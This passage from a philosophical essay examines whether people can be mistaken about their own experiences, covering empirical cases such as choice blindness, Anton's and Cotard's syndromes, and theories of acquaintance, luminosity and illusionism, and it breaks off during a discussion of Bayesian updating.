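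Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The Limits of Color Awareness during Active, Real-World Vision*, tested colour awareness in a more natural setting. Participants wore virtual-reality headsets and looked around real places while the equipment tracked their eyes. The researchers removed the colour from everything except the area each person was looking at. In the most extreme condition, less than five per cent of the display was in colour, and almost a third of the participants failed to notice. In a second study, participants deliberately attended to the edges of the scene and still missed the loss of colour over a large part of their field of view.

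The participants were wrong about the display, but not necessarily about their experience. The edges may have looked grey to them without their noticing, in which case they were wrong about the details of their experience. Or their brains may have filled in the colours they expected, so that the edges really did look coloured. Schwitzgebel and Bayne both recognise that background knowledge could add to experience in this way. Nothing the participants said or did shows which of these happened.

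People may also deny having seen something they did see. In many studies of inattentional blindness, viewers busy with a task fail to report an unexpected object. In *Sensitivity to Visual Features in Inattentional Blindness*, Nartker and colleagues (2025) asked people who said they had noticed nothing to guess where the object had been or what colour it was, and their guesses were better than chance. The researchers also found that people tend to say "no" when they are unsure. Some of those viewers may have had a faint experience of the object and answered cautiously. If so, their reports were false, but they held no firm false belief.

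### Choosing a face and tasting jam

In a choice blindness experiment, people defend a choice they did not make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps, even counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Some people gave reasons that applied only to the rejected face, such as liking the woman's earrings.

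These participants were wrong about their reasons and about what they had just done. They may have been right about how the face in front of them looked, so the result concerns causes and memory.

A later experiment comes closer to present experience. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues asked 180 shoppers to compare two jams or two teas, then sample their favourite again and explain the choice. The jars had two compartments, so the researchers could switch the contents. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams tasted as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit.

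A shopper who explains why she likes the cinnamon while she has grapefruit in her mouth seems to misjudge what she is tasting. But she may only be repeating the opinion she formed a minute earlier, or politely finding something to say. The experiment strongly suggests that people pay little attention to tastes when they talk about them, but it does not show that a shopper who paid attention would mistake grapefruit for cinnamon.

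### Whether ordinary speakers allow unfelt pain

Philosophers often say that the ordinary meaning of "pain" rules out pains that nobody feels and pains that only seem to be there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pain* describes a tension in how people talk about pains. They treat them as private sensations that their owners cannot fail to know about, but also say that a pain is in the left foot and growing.

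The philosophers Justin Sytsma and Kevin Reuter have surveyed ordinary speakers on whether people can be wrong about their own pain. In one of Sytsma's surveys, a badly injured patient becomes absorbed in a conversation or a film and says afterwards that he was not aware of any pain. Most participants thought that he still had the pain but did not feel it, rather than that he had no pain during that time. In *Hallucinating Pain* (2014), Reuter, Phillips and Sytsma reported that many people also accept that someone could hallucinate a pain.

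These surveys undermine the argument that infallibility about pain is part of what "pain" means, at least for ordinary speakers, but they do not show that anyone has ever been wrong about how she feels. Langland-Hassan points out that "pain" can refer to damage in the body as well as to a sensation. Participants who say that the patient still had his pain may mean that his wound was still sending signals, and people can be wrong about their wounds.

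Patients with pain asymbolia, a condition caused by brain damage, say that a pinprick hurts, but they do not mind it and may even smile. Langland-Hassan also cites a brain-damaged patient who could barely locate or describe a painful stimulus, yet found it unpleasant and wanted it to stop. It is hard to say whether either kind of patient is in pain, because pain normally combines a sensation, a dislike of it and a judgment about it, and in these patients the three do not occur together as usual. A patient who is wrong about whether he is in pain may be mistaken about what the word "pain" covers and still know well what he is going through.

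### Blind patients who say they can see

In Anton's syndrome, damage to the visual areas at the back of the brain leaves a patient blind, but she insists that she can see. She may describe the doctor's tie wrongly, walk into furniture, and blame poor light.

She is certainly wrong about her eyesight, but there are at least three accounts of what is happening in her experience.

In *Imagery without Perception*, Goldenberg, Müllbacher and Nowak (1995) argued that a patient who had lost almost all of the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, had vivid mental images and mistook them for sight. If so, the patient was wrong about the cause of the experience, or at most about its broad kind, which was imagining rather than seeing.

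Or she may have no visual experience and still believe that she does. This would be a much more serious mistake, because she would be wrong about an entire sense. Brain damage would have caused the kind of error that Schwitzgebel imagined alien surgeons causing. Even so, she would be right that she is experiencing something, since she can hear the doctor and feel the furniture.

Or her words may not express a belief about her experience at all. Patients with brain damage often fill gaps in their knowledge with invented answers, and a patient asked what she sees may answer as automatically as a sleepy person says "fine" when asked how he is.

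If a blind patient walks confidently across an unfamiliar room, that is good evidence that she believes she can see. It is weaker evidence about her experience, because most people infer that they are having visual experiences from the fact that they can see. Doctors cannot check whether she has visual images, so her case does not clearly show that someone can believe they are having visual experiences when they are not.

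### Patients who say they do not exist

In 1880 the French neurologist Jules Cotard described a woman who said she had no brain, nerves, chest or stomach, and did not need to eat. Psychiatrists now call it Cotard's syndrome when patients say they are dead, that parts of their body are missing, or that they do not exist. Berrios and Luque (1995) analysed a hundred published cases and found that 89 per cent of the patients were depressed and 69 per cent denied their existence.

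A patient who denies that she exists makes a mistake that Descartes thought no one could sustain. Her case suggests that a person can think, and so have a conclusive reason to accept that she exists, and still deny it. It does not refute Descartes's argument, since anyone who judges "I exist" is still right.

The philosopher Alexandre Billon, in *Why Are We Certain That We Exist?* (2015), thinks that many Cotard patients mean what they say. He compares them with people with severe depersonalisation, who say that their thoughts and sensations no longer feel like their own and that they feel like robots or the dead. In his view, Cotard patients can still follow the reasoning behind "I think, therefore I am", but their experience feels different to them. He concludes that ordinary people are certain of their existence because of how their experiences feel, not because of the logic.

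Billon's explanation depends on the patients' sincerity, and the evidence on this is mixed. Some stop eating or ask to be buried, as someone who believed she was dead might. Others keep talking to their doctors and complaining about the food. Langland-Hassan thinks delusions are plausibly beliefs, and argues that if a person can believe aliens are monitoring her, it is hard to see why she could not be wrong about a pain. Other philosophers think a patient hardly believes her statement if she neither acts on it nor reconciles it with anything else she thinks.

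If the patients are sincere, they are wrong about their existence, but a person's existence is not one of her experiences. They come closest to being wrong about whether they have experiences when they say that they feel nothing. Taken literally, this would be a denial of all experience by someone who has it. But patients who say this are often distressed by it, and they may well mean that their feelings have become dull or strange, which could be true.

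### Why nobody has found a clear counterexample

The most plausible mistakes about experience, such as those about the icicle and the blurred edges of vision, concern its kind or its details. None of the cases is an uncontested false positive, in which someone believes she is having an experience when she is having none. False negatives, in which someone is having an experience but believes she is not, are easier to imagine, and a realist may say that illusionists are an example. But anyone who wants to show that the certainty of experience could be an error needs a false positive.

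The difference between misclassifying an experience and being wrong that there is one is less sharp than it looks. Someone who judges "I am having an experience" is also classifying what is going on in them. If "experience" implies a felt quality, as it does for a phenomenal realist, an illusionist can say that this judgment also misclassifies something, as calling cold a pain does. The realist will reply that the student who called cold a pain had to compare two felt qualities to discover his mistake. The cases cannot settle this dispute, because each side describes them in its own terms.

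Nor does the lack of a counterexample count for much. Let I be the hypothesis that people are infallible about whether they are having an experience, F the hypothesis that they are not, and N the fact that nobody has found a clear error. Then

P(I | N) / P(F | N) = [P(I) / P(F)] × [P(N | I) / P(N | F)].

If scientists have found no clear case of someone being wrong about their own experience, how strongly that supports infallibility depends on how likely they were to find one if such errors occurred. Suppose that chance was 90 per cent. Then the probability of finding none is 10 per cent if people are fallible and 100 per cent if they are infallible, so finding none multiplies the odds of infallibility by ten. But if nobody could recognise such an error, scientists would be expected to find none either way, and the lack of clear cases is almost no evidence for infallibility.

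It is hard to see how anyone could recognise a person's mistake about their own experience. To show that a woman who sincerely reports a feeling has none, a scientist would need a sign of feeling that does not depend on reports. But scientists find signs of feeling by looking for brain activity that goes with people's reports. If the sign were missing in a woman who insisted that she felt something, they could conclude that she was wrong or that the sign was unreliable, and the reports on which the sign was based would support the second conclusion.

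Bayne offers some evidence that people's reports of their experience are accurate. The reports mostly match what people can do, so someone who says she has a red experience can usually pick out the red tomato, and different people's reports mostly agree. This is a good reason to trust everyday reports about the broad kind of experience someone is having. But it isn't evidence that a felt quality exists, because a zombie would pick out the same tomato and give the same report.

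People also have no way of catching the error themselves. The student could correct his mistake because he went back to the sensation and found it was cold. A woman who believed she felt something when she felt nothing would have no sensation to go back to, and if the cause of her belief were still at work, she would check and still believe she felt it.

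## Acquaintance: the claim that nothing stands between us and our experience

Someone who believed that she felt something when she felt nothing could not catch her own mistake. Some philosophers answer that no one could make this mistake, because people are acquainted with their experiences. They understand acquaintance as a direct relation, with no signal, picture or inference in between that could go wrong. Bertrand Russell made the idea famous in 1912. He thought a person can doubt whether the table in front of her exists, because light, eyes and nerves stand between her and the table, but cannot doubt the existence of what is directly present to her mind. If his successors are right, her certainty about her experience is more than a very strong belief, because the experience itself supports it.

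### Armstrong's objection

In 1963, the philosopher David Armstrong published the argument that any such view has to answer. Barz's *Infallibility, Acquaintance, and Phenomenal Concepts* sets it out roughly as follows.

1. If two things are distinct, either could exist without the other.
2. A person's judgment that she is having an experience is distinct from the experience.
3. So she could make the judgment without having the experience.

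Armstrong took the principle about distinct things from David Hume. Armstrong's argument needs no example of anyone who went wrong, so it does not depend on what happened to the student with the icicle. Showing that such judgments are extremely reliable would not answer the argument either. Even if a law of nature ensured that people judged that they were in pain only when they were, the judgment and the pain would still be two things, and under different laws one could occur without the other.

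The principle is plausible only if "distinct" means that two things do not overlap, so that neither is part of the other. It is not enough that they are not identical. A wooden cross is not identical to its horizontal bar, since the bar weighs less, but the cross could not exist without the bar. Barz thinks that judgments and experiences normally do not overlap. A judgment consists of concepts, and a concept, such as the concept of a tree, does not usually contain what it is about.

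One way to resist Armstrong is to deny that distinct things can always exist apart. The philosopher Frank Jackson pointed out that a husband and his wife are distinct, although nobody can be a husband without having a wife. This reply does little to defend certainty, because the man could have existed without her and not been a husband. Similarly, a judgment might exist without the experience and be false. More recent defenders of certainty think instead that a few judgments contain the experiences they are about, as a cross contains its bar, and so are not distinct from them.

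### Mary's concepts of red

Chalmers develops the most detailed account of such a judgment, using Mary, the colour scientist who first sees red as an adult. She can think of a tomato's look as "this quality", but she also gains a pure concept of it, which Chalmers labels R.

- With a relational concept, she thinks of the look as the one that red things typically cause, either in her community or in herself. She could do this before she had ever seen red. The two versions can pick out different looks if her colour vision differs from everyone else's. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin has argued, from the genetics of colour blindness, that a small number of people may really see red and green the other way round.
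- A direct concept is a pure concept that she forms by attending to the quality while she is experiencing it, so that the quality itself gives the concept its content.

Mary can go back to her black-and-white room and still remember what red looks like. Her concept is then pure but no longer direct, and it is probably less precise, because people are bad at remembering exact shades.

Chalmers uses a second character, Inverted Mary, to support the idea that the quality supplies the content. She is physically identical to Mary, but tomatoes give her the kind of experience that Mary would get from grass. Both women see their first tomato and say, "So that's what it's like." Chalmers thinks they have learned different things. Since their brains and surroundings are the same, the difference between their thoughts must come from their different experiences.

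Philosophers already knew of cases in which physically similar people have different thoughts. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the lakes contain a liquid other than H₂O, so that people there think about that liquid when they think "water". Without chemistry, neither we nor they could tell which liquid was in a glass. According to Chalmers, however, once Mary has seen the tomato, she can rule out the possibility that tomatoes look to her the way they look to Inverted Mary.

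Chalmers calls this account a plausible working hypothesis, mainly because he finds it hard to conceive of two Marys with the same brains and experiences but different concepts of red. He also assumes phenomenal realism. Someone who thinks that a complete physical description settles how tomatoes look will deny that Inverted Mary makes sense. So he can show at most that a realist has an answer to Armstrong.

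### A belief that contains its experience

Suppose Mary attends to the look of the tomato and thinks "this quality is R", forming both concepts in the same act of attention. Chalmers calls this a direct phenomenal belief. The experience provides both the thing she is thinking about and what she thinks about it, so the two must match and the belief cannot be false. Katalin Balog compares the direct concept to a word in quotation marks. She holds that a direct concept contains an experience in much the same way as the expression "'tree'" contains the word it refers to. Armstrong's argument fails for such beliefs because they overlap with their objects.

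The guarantee depends on how Mary forms the belief as well as on what she believes. If she forms R by attending to the left half of a red wall and then applies it to the right half, she may well be correct, but she could have been wrong.

Chalmers says himself that the thesis covers much less than people usually want.

- It excludes ordinary beliefs such as "I am in pain" or "I am having a red experience". A person who has such a belief is applying a concept she already had to a new case, and she can misapply it.
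- It excludes all negative beliefs, such as "I am not in pain".
- It does not imply that people know about all their experiences. Most pass without any belief about them, and some may be too brief or too faint for anyone to attend to.
- People can be wrong about whether one of their beliefs is direct.

The icicle case is therefore not a counterexample. Chalmers thinks that if the student formed a direct concept at all, it was a concept of the cold he felt, and his mistake was to classify that feeling as something else. But this does not guarantee that the woman who says "I have a headache" is right. The belief that cannot be false is one she could at best express as "it is like this". Nobody else could fully share that belief, so Chalmers has to answer Wittgenstein's doubts about private language.

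Chalmers's example of a failed attempt is Nancy, who looks at a coloured square and attends to its colour as if it were one exact shade, without noticing that the left and right sides are slightly different reds. Her phrase "this shade" cannot refer to one red rather than the other, so it refers to nothing. She may still form a thought that resembles a direct belief, perhaps about a shade in between, and if she has read some philosophy she may be convinced that it cannot be false. Chalmers thinks such failures happen only when the person has not picked out any quality.

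Barz describes a harder case, adapted from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. A man attends to the slightly irregular outline he sees when looking at a tomato, but his mind smooths it out, and he forms the concept of a perfect circle. He has formed the concept from a real feature of his experience, but the concept does not fit that experience. Barz admits that this is very unlikely to happen to a normal person. He thinks a defender can avoid the problem entirely only by taking the concept to refer to that particular experience and not to a kind of experience. The belief then comes close to "I am having this one", which is safe from error but no longer describes the experience.

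### Whether the thesis is true only by definition

Chalmers concedes that his thesis follows almost directly from how he defines a direct belief. Similarly, a lottery company could truthfully promise that nobody who buys a winning ticket will lose, but this would not help anyone choose a ticket.

Chalmers gives two answers. First, the definition does not guarantee that any direct beliefs exist, so it is a substantial claim that people such as Mary have them. Second, we may be able to identify these beliefs without first checking that they are true. If Nancy's kind of failure is the only kind, every belief a person forms by this sort of attention will be true as long as she has picked out some quality. Chalmers does not try to settle whether it is the only kind, and he bases no further claims on infallibility.

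He also denies that direct beliefs are trivial in the way that the lost hiker's "I am here" is. Mary's belief rules out her seeing the tomato as green or grey.

Barz instead argues that even if direct beliefs are infallible, acquaintance does not explain why. A man might say, "I am uttering 'shoo-be-doo-be-doo' now," where the quoted sounds stand for the very sounds he is making. He cannot say this falsely, but only because saying it makes it true, as with "I'm speaking." Barz thinks direct beliefs are infallible in the same way.

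He supports this with two comparisons. Someone who judges "I am not having this experience" about a present experience judges falsely, even though she is just as acquainted with it as someone who judges that she is having it. And a zombie, which is acquainted with nothing, still cannot be wrong when it judges "I am thinking."

Barz seems right about this, so a belief's infallibility doesn't show that its owner has a special insight into her mind. As he says, why the belief is true and how she knows that it is true are separate questions. He suggests that she might know it simply by reflecting that beliefs of this kind make themselves true. But she would first have to know that her belief is of this kind, and Nancy would have been wrong about that.

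### Why Chalmers relies on acquaintance

Chalmers asks why people can form direct concepts of their experiences but not of other things about themselves, such as their height. A man can think of his height as "my height", "this height" or "two metres", but his actual height never becomes part of the thought. Suppose a post is two metres tall but looks one metre tall. Someone who forms a concept of its height just by looking will think of one metre. The post's real height affects her concept only by affecting how the post looks to her. With an experience, there seems to be no further appearance between the experience and the concept.

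He infers that people have a special relation to their experiences, which he calls acquaintance, and he uses it to explain how they know about those experiences. He says a direct belief has some justification because the person who holds it is acquainted with the quality it is about. This justification is not absolute, because a person might be so confused that she accepted both the belief and its denial, and then she would not be entitled to either.

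Gertler (2012), in *Renewed Acquaintance*, adds an example of a belief that is bound to be true but isn't knowledge. Suppose an evil genius controls her thoughts and makes her believe that an evil genius controls her thoughts. Her belief is true and was caused by the fact that makes it true, but she doesn't know that it is true.

Chalmers first introduces acquaintance simply as whatever relation makes direct concepts possible, and he admits that this does not yet explain much. He thinks there is reason to posit it because one relation can account both for Mary's special understanding of red and for her special entitlement to believe that she is experiencing it. Russell thought that people are acquainted with acquaintance itself, but Chalmers does not need this claim. His argument is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how much better acquaintance explains these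 things than rival accounts do.

### Gertler's more modest version

Gertler asks her readers to pinch themselves gently and attend to the feeling. She thinks some of the judgments people make this way are knowledge by acquaintance, meaning they meet three conditions.

- The connection between the judgment and the experience that makes it true is not merely causal.
- The person's justification comes only from her conscious states at the time.
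- Her justification is stronger than for any judgment about the world that fails either of the other conditions.

She does not claim that these judgments are infallible or absolutely certain. She compares them to mathematics, where some people think that pure reason gives stronger justification than observation can. They can still admit that people make careless mistakes in arithmetic and that some problems are too hard for anyone. In the same way, someone may know by acquaintance that they feel a pinch and still miscount the speckles on the hen they seem to see.

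Schwitzgebel's objection to views like this is that a person's judgment expresses only what she is inclined to believe about the pinch, which may differ from how it feels. Gertler accepts this but replies that in the good cases the feeling is itself part of the pinch's seeming a certain way to the person. The person's judgment then expresses what she is inclined to believe and is also directly connected to the feeling.

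Gertler points out that no list of mistakes can refute her, since she claims only that some judgments are like this. But claiming only this much also limits what her view can offer someone who wants to be certain now. Attention, expectations and other beliefs influence what a person is inclined to believe about a feeling. To be certain, the person would need assurance that none of these had interfered this time, but Gertler's conditions do not require that assurance.

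### Tasting something before classifying it

Giustina and Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, look for the secure relation in a kind of awareness more basic than belief. Seeing a green tree is different from seeing that the tree is green. A cat with no concept of toast can smell burning toast, so it can be aware of the toast without being aware that toast is burning. Giustina and Kriegel draw the same distinction for introspection. A person can be aware of her hunger or aware that she is hungry, and only the second requires the concept of hunger.

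Suppose someone drinks from an Orangina can that, unknown to her, contains chocolate milk. For a moment she may be too surprised to say what she is tasting, though she is fully aware of the taste. Similarly, a dental patient may classify pressure as a dull pain and then correct himself, although the feeling has not changed. Giustina and Kriegel think that every known introspective error arises in classifying an experience, and they challenge critics to find an exception.

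In perception, someone may believe that she sees a butterfly because she has mistaken another flying creature for one, or because she is hallucinating and nothing is there. Giustina and Kriegel know of no introspective counterpart to the hallucination. They explain this with a theory on which every conscious experience represents itself as well as the world, and has whatever felt quality it represents itself as having. A woman absorbed in a sunset might give 80 per cent of her attention to the sunset and 20 per cent to her seeing of it. When she introspects, the proportions reverse, but no new state appears that could misrepresent the old one. On this theory, awareness of an experience cannot get its felt quality wrong, because the way the experience represents itself determines that quality. Giustina and Kriegel assume the theory without arguing for it, and they present the infallibility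 as conditional on it.

Their distinction explains well why so many apparent errors about experience look like errors of classification, but it explains less about certainty. The woman with the chocolate milk has not yet judged anything, so there is nothing for her to be certain of. Once she judges "this is chocolate", she can be wrong. They think she might be safe from error if she judged only "this is like that", pointing twice at the same taste. That judgment resembles the belief that Chalmers treats as safe from error.

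Awareness of one's own experience may also have a counterpart to hallucination. Illusionists think that whenever people seem to be aware of a felt quality in themselves, they are like someone who hallucinates a butterfly. Illusionists can still accept much of the theory, since both sides can say that a brain state represents itself as having a reddish feel. They disagree about whether representing such a feel is enough to produce one.

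### Whether an experience can justify a belief

Chalmers's and Gertler's accounts both require an experience, which is not a judgment, to justify a judgment. Philosophers of the Vienna Circle argued about whether this is possible in the 1930s. Otto Neurath held that people can check sentences only against other sentences. He thought that even the simplest observation report should name the observer and the time, and that scientists may reject it if it conflicts with too much else. He compared scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea because they can never put it into dry dock.

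Moritz Schlick thought this would leave science with no contact with the world. He believed that a person can understand some statements, such as "here now blue", only by attending to what she is experiencing, so that she sees the statement is true as soon as she understands it. But she can't write it down, because "At noon I saw blue" is an ordinary claim about the past, which might be false. Chalmers's direct beliefs have the same weakness, because a direct concept lasts only as long as the experience. If Schlick and Chalmers are right, people have moments of certainty but cannot preserve that certainty and build on it. Chalmers says he has done nothing to close the gap between knowledge of experience and knowledge of the outside world.

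In the 1956 essay that introduced the tie salesman, Sellars called the idea that experience gives people ready-made knowledge "the Myth of the Given". His clearest argument against it is that the following three claims cannot all be true.

- If a person senses something red, she knows, without inferring it, that it is red.
- People do not have to learn how to sense things.
- People do have to learn how to know that something is red, or that anything is of a certain kind.

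Chalmers rejects the claim that sensing automatically gives us knowledge, because knowledge requires belief and people seldom form beliefs about their experiences. Sellars also rejected this claim, so his argument does not count against Chalmers's view.

Later philosophers, including Laurence BonJour, Donald Davidson and John McDowell, raised a harder objection. If experiences do not involve concepts, a person cannot infer a belief from one, because inference connects things that have conceptual content. An experience might still cause a belief, but so might a blow to the head, and that would not justify the belief. So it seems that experiences cannot justify beliefs at all.

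Chalmers replies that there is another possibility, since an experience can be part of a belief. He compares this to inferring one belief from another, where the contents have to be suitably related, the first belief has to produce the second in the right way, and the person has to be justified in holding the first. In his account, the content of the belief matches the quality of the experience, the quality is part of the belief, and the person is acquainted with the quality.

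This shows that inference and mere causation are not the only options. But an experience's being part of a belief does not by itself give the person a reason to hold that belief, just as making the sounds "shoo-be-doo-be-doo" gives the speaker no insight into them. So acquaintance has to provide the reason, and the comparison with inference does not show how it does so. Chalmers thinks that people accept, before any philosophy, that a feeling can entitle someone to believe that she has it. He also thinks that nobody has given a good argument against this. He is right that the burden of proof does not lie only on him. But an illusionist can say that this everyday idea is part of the illusion.

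### Whether acquaintance yields certainty

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers argued that only acquaintance could make people certain of their experiences. He was arguing against reliabilism, the view that a belief is knowledge if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone whose belief rests only on a reliable process can't rule out that the process has failed this time. Chalmers thinks that someone acquainted with an experience can rule out every possibility in which the experience is missing.

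Bayne (2001), in *Chalmers on the justification of phenomenal judgments*, denies that acquaintance has this advantage. The version of the objection that Chalmers answers starts from the fact that people are acquainted even with experiences they are not attending to, and are not certain of those experiences. Certainty therefore requires more than acquaintance, such as attention and a clear head. But people cannot be certain that they are attending properly, so they cannot rule out that something has gone wrong.

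Chalmers replies that this confuses the possibility that a belief is uncertain with the possibility that it is false. A woman who cannot be certain that she is attending properly may be unable to rule out the first, but it does not follow that she cannot rule out the second. She can be certain that it hurts without being certain that she is certain.

The logic of this reply is sound, but it does not show that acquaintance rules out every possibility in which the belief is false. Chalmers offers the claim that it does as a way to capture the special standing people give to such beliefs, and he says the matter needs more work.

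The most important possibility is that of zombies. Sydney Shoemaker had argued against realists that if zombies are possible, they form the same beliefs about their experiences as we do, and by the same mechanisms. He concluded that since the zombies' beliefs are false and unjustified, ours must be unjustified too. Chalmers answers that zombies do not have the same beliefs. Zombie Mary leaves her room, sees a tomato and says, "So that's what it's like," but her concept is empty, because she has no quality to fill the place that red fills in Mary's thought. She may get better at sorting tomatoes and think that she has learned something, but she has discovered no new fact.

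If Chalmers is right, Mary has a reason for her belief and Zombie Mary doesn't, so Shoemaker's argument fails. But Zombie Mary would be just as convinced, and Chalmers has already granted that a person can be wrong about whether she has a direct belief. He can reply that Mary doesn't need a neutral argument that would convince either woman, because she has the red look itself. Similarly, people who are awake may know that they are awake, although dreamers often think they are awake too. This comparison helps explain how Mary could have knowledge, but not how she could be certain, since Descartes used dreams to show that even a person who is awake can doubt what she sees.

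### Shabasson's four pictures

Shabasson thinks the problem is more basic than justification. His case against the four versions of realism depends on how an experience could be related to its owner's awareness of it.

Suppose first that the awareness can be mistaken. Shabasson imagines a chamber that manipulates its occupant's brain for ten minutes. On one setting she is in agony but is aware of it as pleasure, and afterwards she remembers a delightful time. On the other she has intense pleasure but is aware of it as agony. He bets that everyone would choose the setting on which she is aware of pleasure. If so, what the ten minutes are like for her depends only on the awareness, not on the supposed experience behind it.

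His other cases follow from this one. If we drop the experience and keep only the awareness, there is nothing to be aware of. If we keep only the experience, we get a person with pains she knows nothing about. He asks the reader to choose between an anaesthetic that prevents pain and one that only prevents patients from being aware of their pain, and he thinks no patient could care which she received. In the last case, experience and infallible awareness always occur together, as many defenders of acquaintance believe. Then part of what makes a state an experience is that the person having it knows it is one, and Shabasson objects that this makes any definition of experience circular. It is like defining a cow as an animal that Prince Charles knows to be a cow. To find out whether Wendy is a cow, we would have to find out whether Prince Charles knows that she is, and for that we would already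 need to know whether she is a cow.

The chamber is the most persuasive part of the argument, but it depends on what it is like to be aware of agony as pleasure. If this feels delightful, the occupant is having a delightful experience, and "agony" is a label for something she doesn't feel. If it feels like nothing and she merely believes that she is enjoying herself, it is much less obvious that anyone should choose the chamber.

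The charge of circularity is weaker. Suppose there were a being who necessarily knew everything. Then every cow would necessarily be an animal that this being knew to be a cow, but zoologists could still define cows without mentioning the being. Likewise, awareness could always accompany experience without being part of its definition. Shabasson could reply that many realists make awareness part of what an experience is. But some of them also think that experience cannot be defined in other terms, so the failure of one more definition would not trouble them.

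Chalmers does not fit easily into any of the four pictures either. He thinks that everyone who has an experience is acquainted with it, but he does not count acquaintance as knowledge or belief. He suggests that having a quality may just be being acquainted with it, in which case there are not two components to fit together. To refute this, Shabasson would need to show that there is no awareness without knowledge. Shabasson calls illusionism only probably true, because he cannot rule out that experience is real but beyond human understanding.

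### A morning that slowly warms

Timothy Williamson's argument in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) applies even if experiences are real and people are acquainted with them. He calls a condition luminous if, whenever it holds, a person is in a position to know that it holds. Philosophers had often assumed that feelings are luminous, and Williamson tests this assumption on the feeling of cold.

A man feels freezing cold at dawn. He warms up so gradually that he notices no change from one moment to the next, and by noon he feels hot. All morning he thinks about how warm or cold he feels. If dawn is at six, noon comes 21.6 million milliseconds later. Williamson's argument then needs four premises.

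1. At dawn, the man feels cold.
2. At noon, he does not feel cold.
3. If he feels cold at any moment, he knows at that moment that he feels cold.
4. If he knows at any moment that he feels cold, he still feels cold one millisecond later.

He feels cold at dawn, so by the third premise he knows it, and by the fourth he still feels cold a millisecond later. The same reasoning applies to each following millisecond, so after 21.6 million steps he feels cold at noon, which contradicts the second premise. The first two premises are part of the story, so either the third or the fourth is false.

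Williamson defends the fourth premise by arguing that knowledge needs a margin for error. A woman who judges by eye that a tree is at least twenty metres tall does not know this if the tree is exactly twenty metres tall, since she would have judged the same if it had been a centimetre shorter. Similarly, the man is almost exactly as confident that he feels cold as he will be a millisecond later, on almost the same basis. If he has stopped feeling cold by then, his later confidence is misplaced, which makes his earlier confidence too unreliable to be knowledge. So Williamson rejects the third premise and concludes that at some point in the morning the man feels cold but is not in a position to know it.

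The argument resembles the ancient puzzle about removing grains one at a time from a heap of sand, which never seems to stop being a heap. That puzzle arises because "heap" is vague. Williamson replies that his argument still works if we give "feels cold" an exact boundary, because the fourth premise depends on how finely the man can tell his feelings apart, not on vagueness.

Critics such as Brian Weatherson and Selim Berker object that Williamson treats the man's feeling and his belief about it as separate, like the tree and the woman's estimate of it. If the feeling and the belief are linked by their nature, they may change together at the boundary. Suppose a man who is paying attention feels cold exactly when he is confident enough to believe that he does. As soon as he stops feeling cold, he stops believing it, so he never has a false belief that would cast doubt on the true one he held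 a millisecond earlier. This protects his knowledge, but it makes the feeling depend on what he is inclined to judge, which brings the account closer to Frankish's view of experience than most defenders of acquaintance would like.

On Chalmers's account, the belief instead depends on the feeling. As the man warms up, the quality in his direct concept changes with the feeling at every moment, so his thought "it is like this" remains true all morning. The thought that he feels cold is different, because it uses a concept he already had, which he can misapply in borderline cases. Chalmers can therefore accept Williamson's conclusion, and he never claimed that people can know about every experience they have.

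Williamson's argument also leaves open whether anyone ever believes falsely that he feels cold. Near the boundary, the man might feel cold and truly believe that he does, but be too close to error to know it. At dawn, when he is freezing, he does know it. A woman with a splitting headache is in the same position. The argument might apply to experience in general if a patient could keep asking herself whether she felt anything while an anaesthetic slowly took effect. At some moment she might still feel something faint and be unable to know it, but someone who is wide awake is nowhere near that boundary.

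## Explaining the certainty as a product of how the brain processes information

Defenders of acquaintance describe what a direct relation to experience would do for a person but say little about what in her brain could do it. When a woman writes "I am certain that I feel this", nerves control the muscles that move her hand, so something in her brain produces both the words and the confidence behind them. Chalmers thinks that no functional explanation will account for experience itself, but he expects one to account for such claims. He uses the term "meta-problem of consciousness" for the problem of explaining why people think and say that consciousness is hard to explain.

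### Drawing the machinery

Bensinger is an illusionist, but after more than ten years he still has the impression that his own consciousness could not fail to be there. He distrusts this impression because he cannot diagram a mechanism that would make it infallible. A diagram can show how a brain learns how loud a refrigerator is. The motor shakes the air, the air shakes the eardrum, and the ear sends signals that change the brain. A similar diagram could show one part of the brain detecting the state of another part. Neither process is infallible, because any step in either one can fail.

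Suppose that one group of neurons did have infallible access to an experience. Before the person could say so, that group would have to pass the information to the neurons that control speech, and a gamma ray could corrupt the message on the way. The receiving neurons would also have to learn that the information could not be wrong, and a gamma ray could corrupt that message too. If the certainty belonged only to the first group of neurons, for a moment, and never reached the person's memory, inner speech or hands, it would not be the certainty that people talk and write about. Bensinger also asks how anyone could build even that small part so that it could not be wrong about its own state and rationally knew this.

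He grants that programmers can write a software agent that never makes a mistake about the tiles around it in a virtual world. But he thinks the agent could not rationally become 100 per cent certain that its perception never fails. Its programmers could not be certain of this either, because a program that checks their code may contain errors of its own or run on faulty hardware.

Bensinger also does not think a mind must know itself better than its surroundings. He imagines DescartesBot, a robot with terrible sensors and excellent access to its own states. Whether people resemble DescartesBot is an empirical question. He thinks they are nearly its opposite, since they are often wrong about their own motives but rarely about the size of a chair.

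Part of the challenge has an answer. In the beliefs that Chalmers describes, the experience is part of the belief, so no message has to travel between them. Similarly, a computer memory cell that copies another may copy it wrongly, but a cell that stands for whatever number it holds cannot hold the wrong number. Such a cell is easy to diagram, but it is infallible only in the way that someone who says "I'm speaking" is, and the diagram contains nothing that knows the cell is infallible. Bensinger may be asking too much when he demands that knowledge as well, since a person can be certain of something without being certain that she is certain. But his demand is fair to the many people who claim to know that they could not be wrong about their experience.

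### Why a robot should be certain of something

A system that can fail at every point may still have a good reason to be completely confident of something. Schwarz (2018) argues in *Imaginary Foundations* that an efficient perceiver would have such a reason whenever it received a signal from its senses.

He starts with the rain outside his window. The water in the street might be vodka, the rain might belong to a film set, or the window might be a very good screen. Seeing the rain should therefore not make him certain that it is raining, but it should change his beliefs in some definite way. The standard rule for such changes comes from Bayesian probability theory, which treats beliefs as degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. Someone who learns E should now be as confident of any claim A as she previously was of A on the assumption that E:

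P_new(A) = P_old(A | E).

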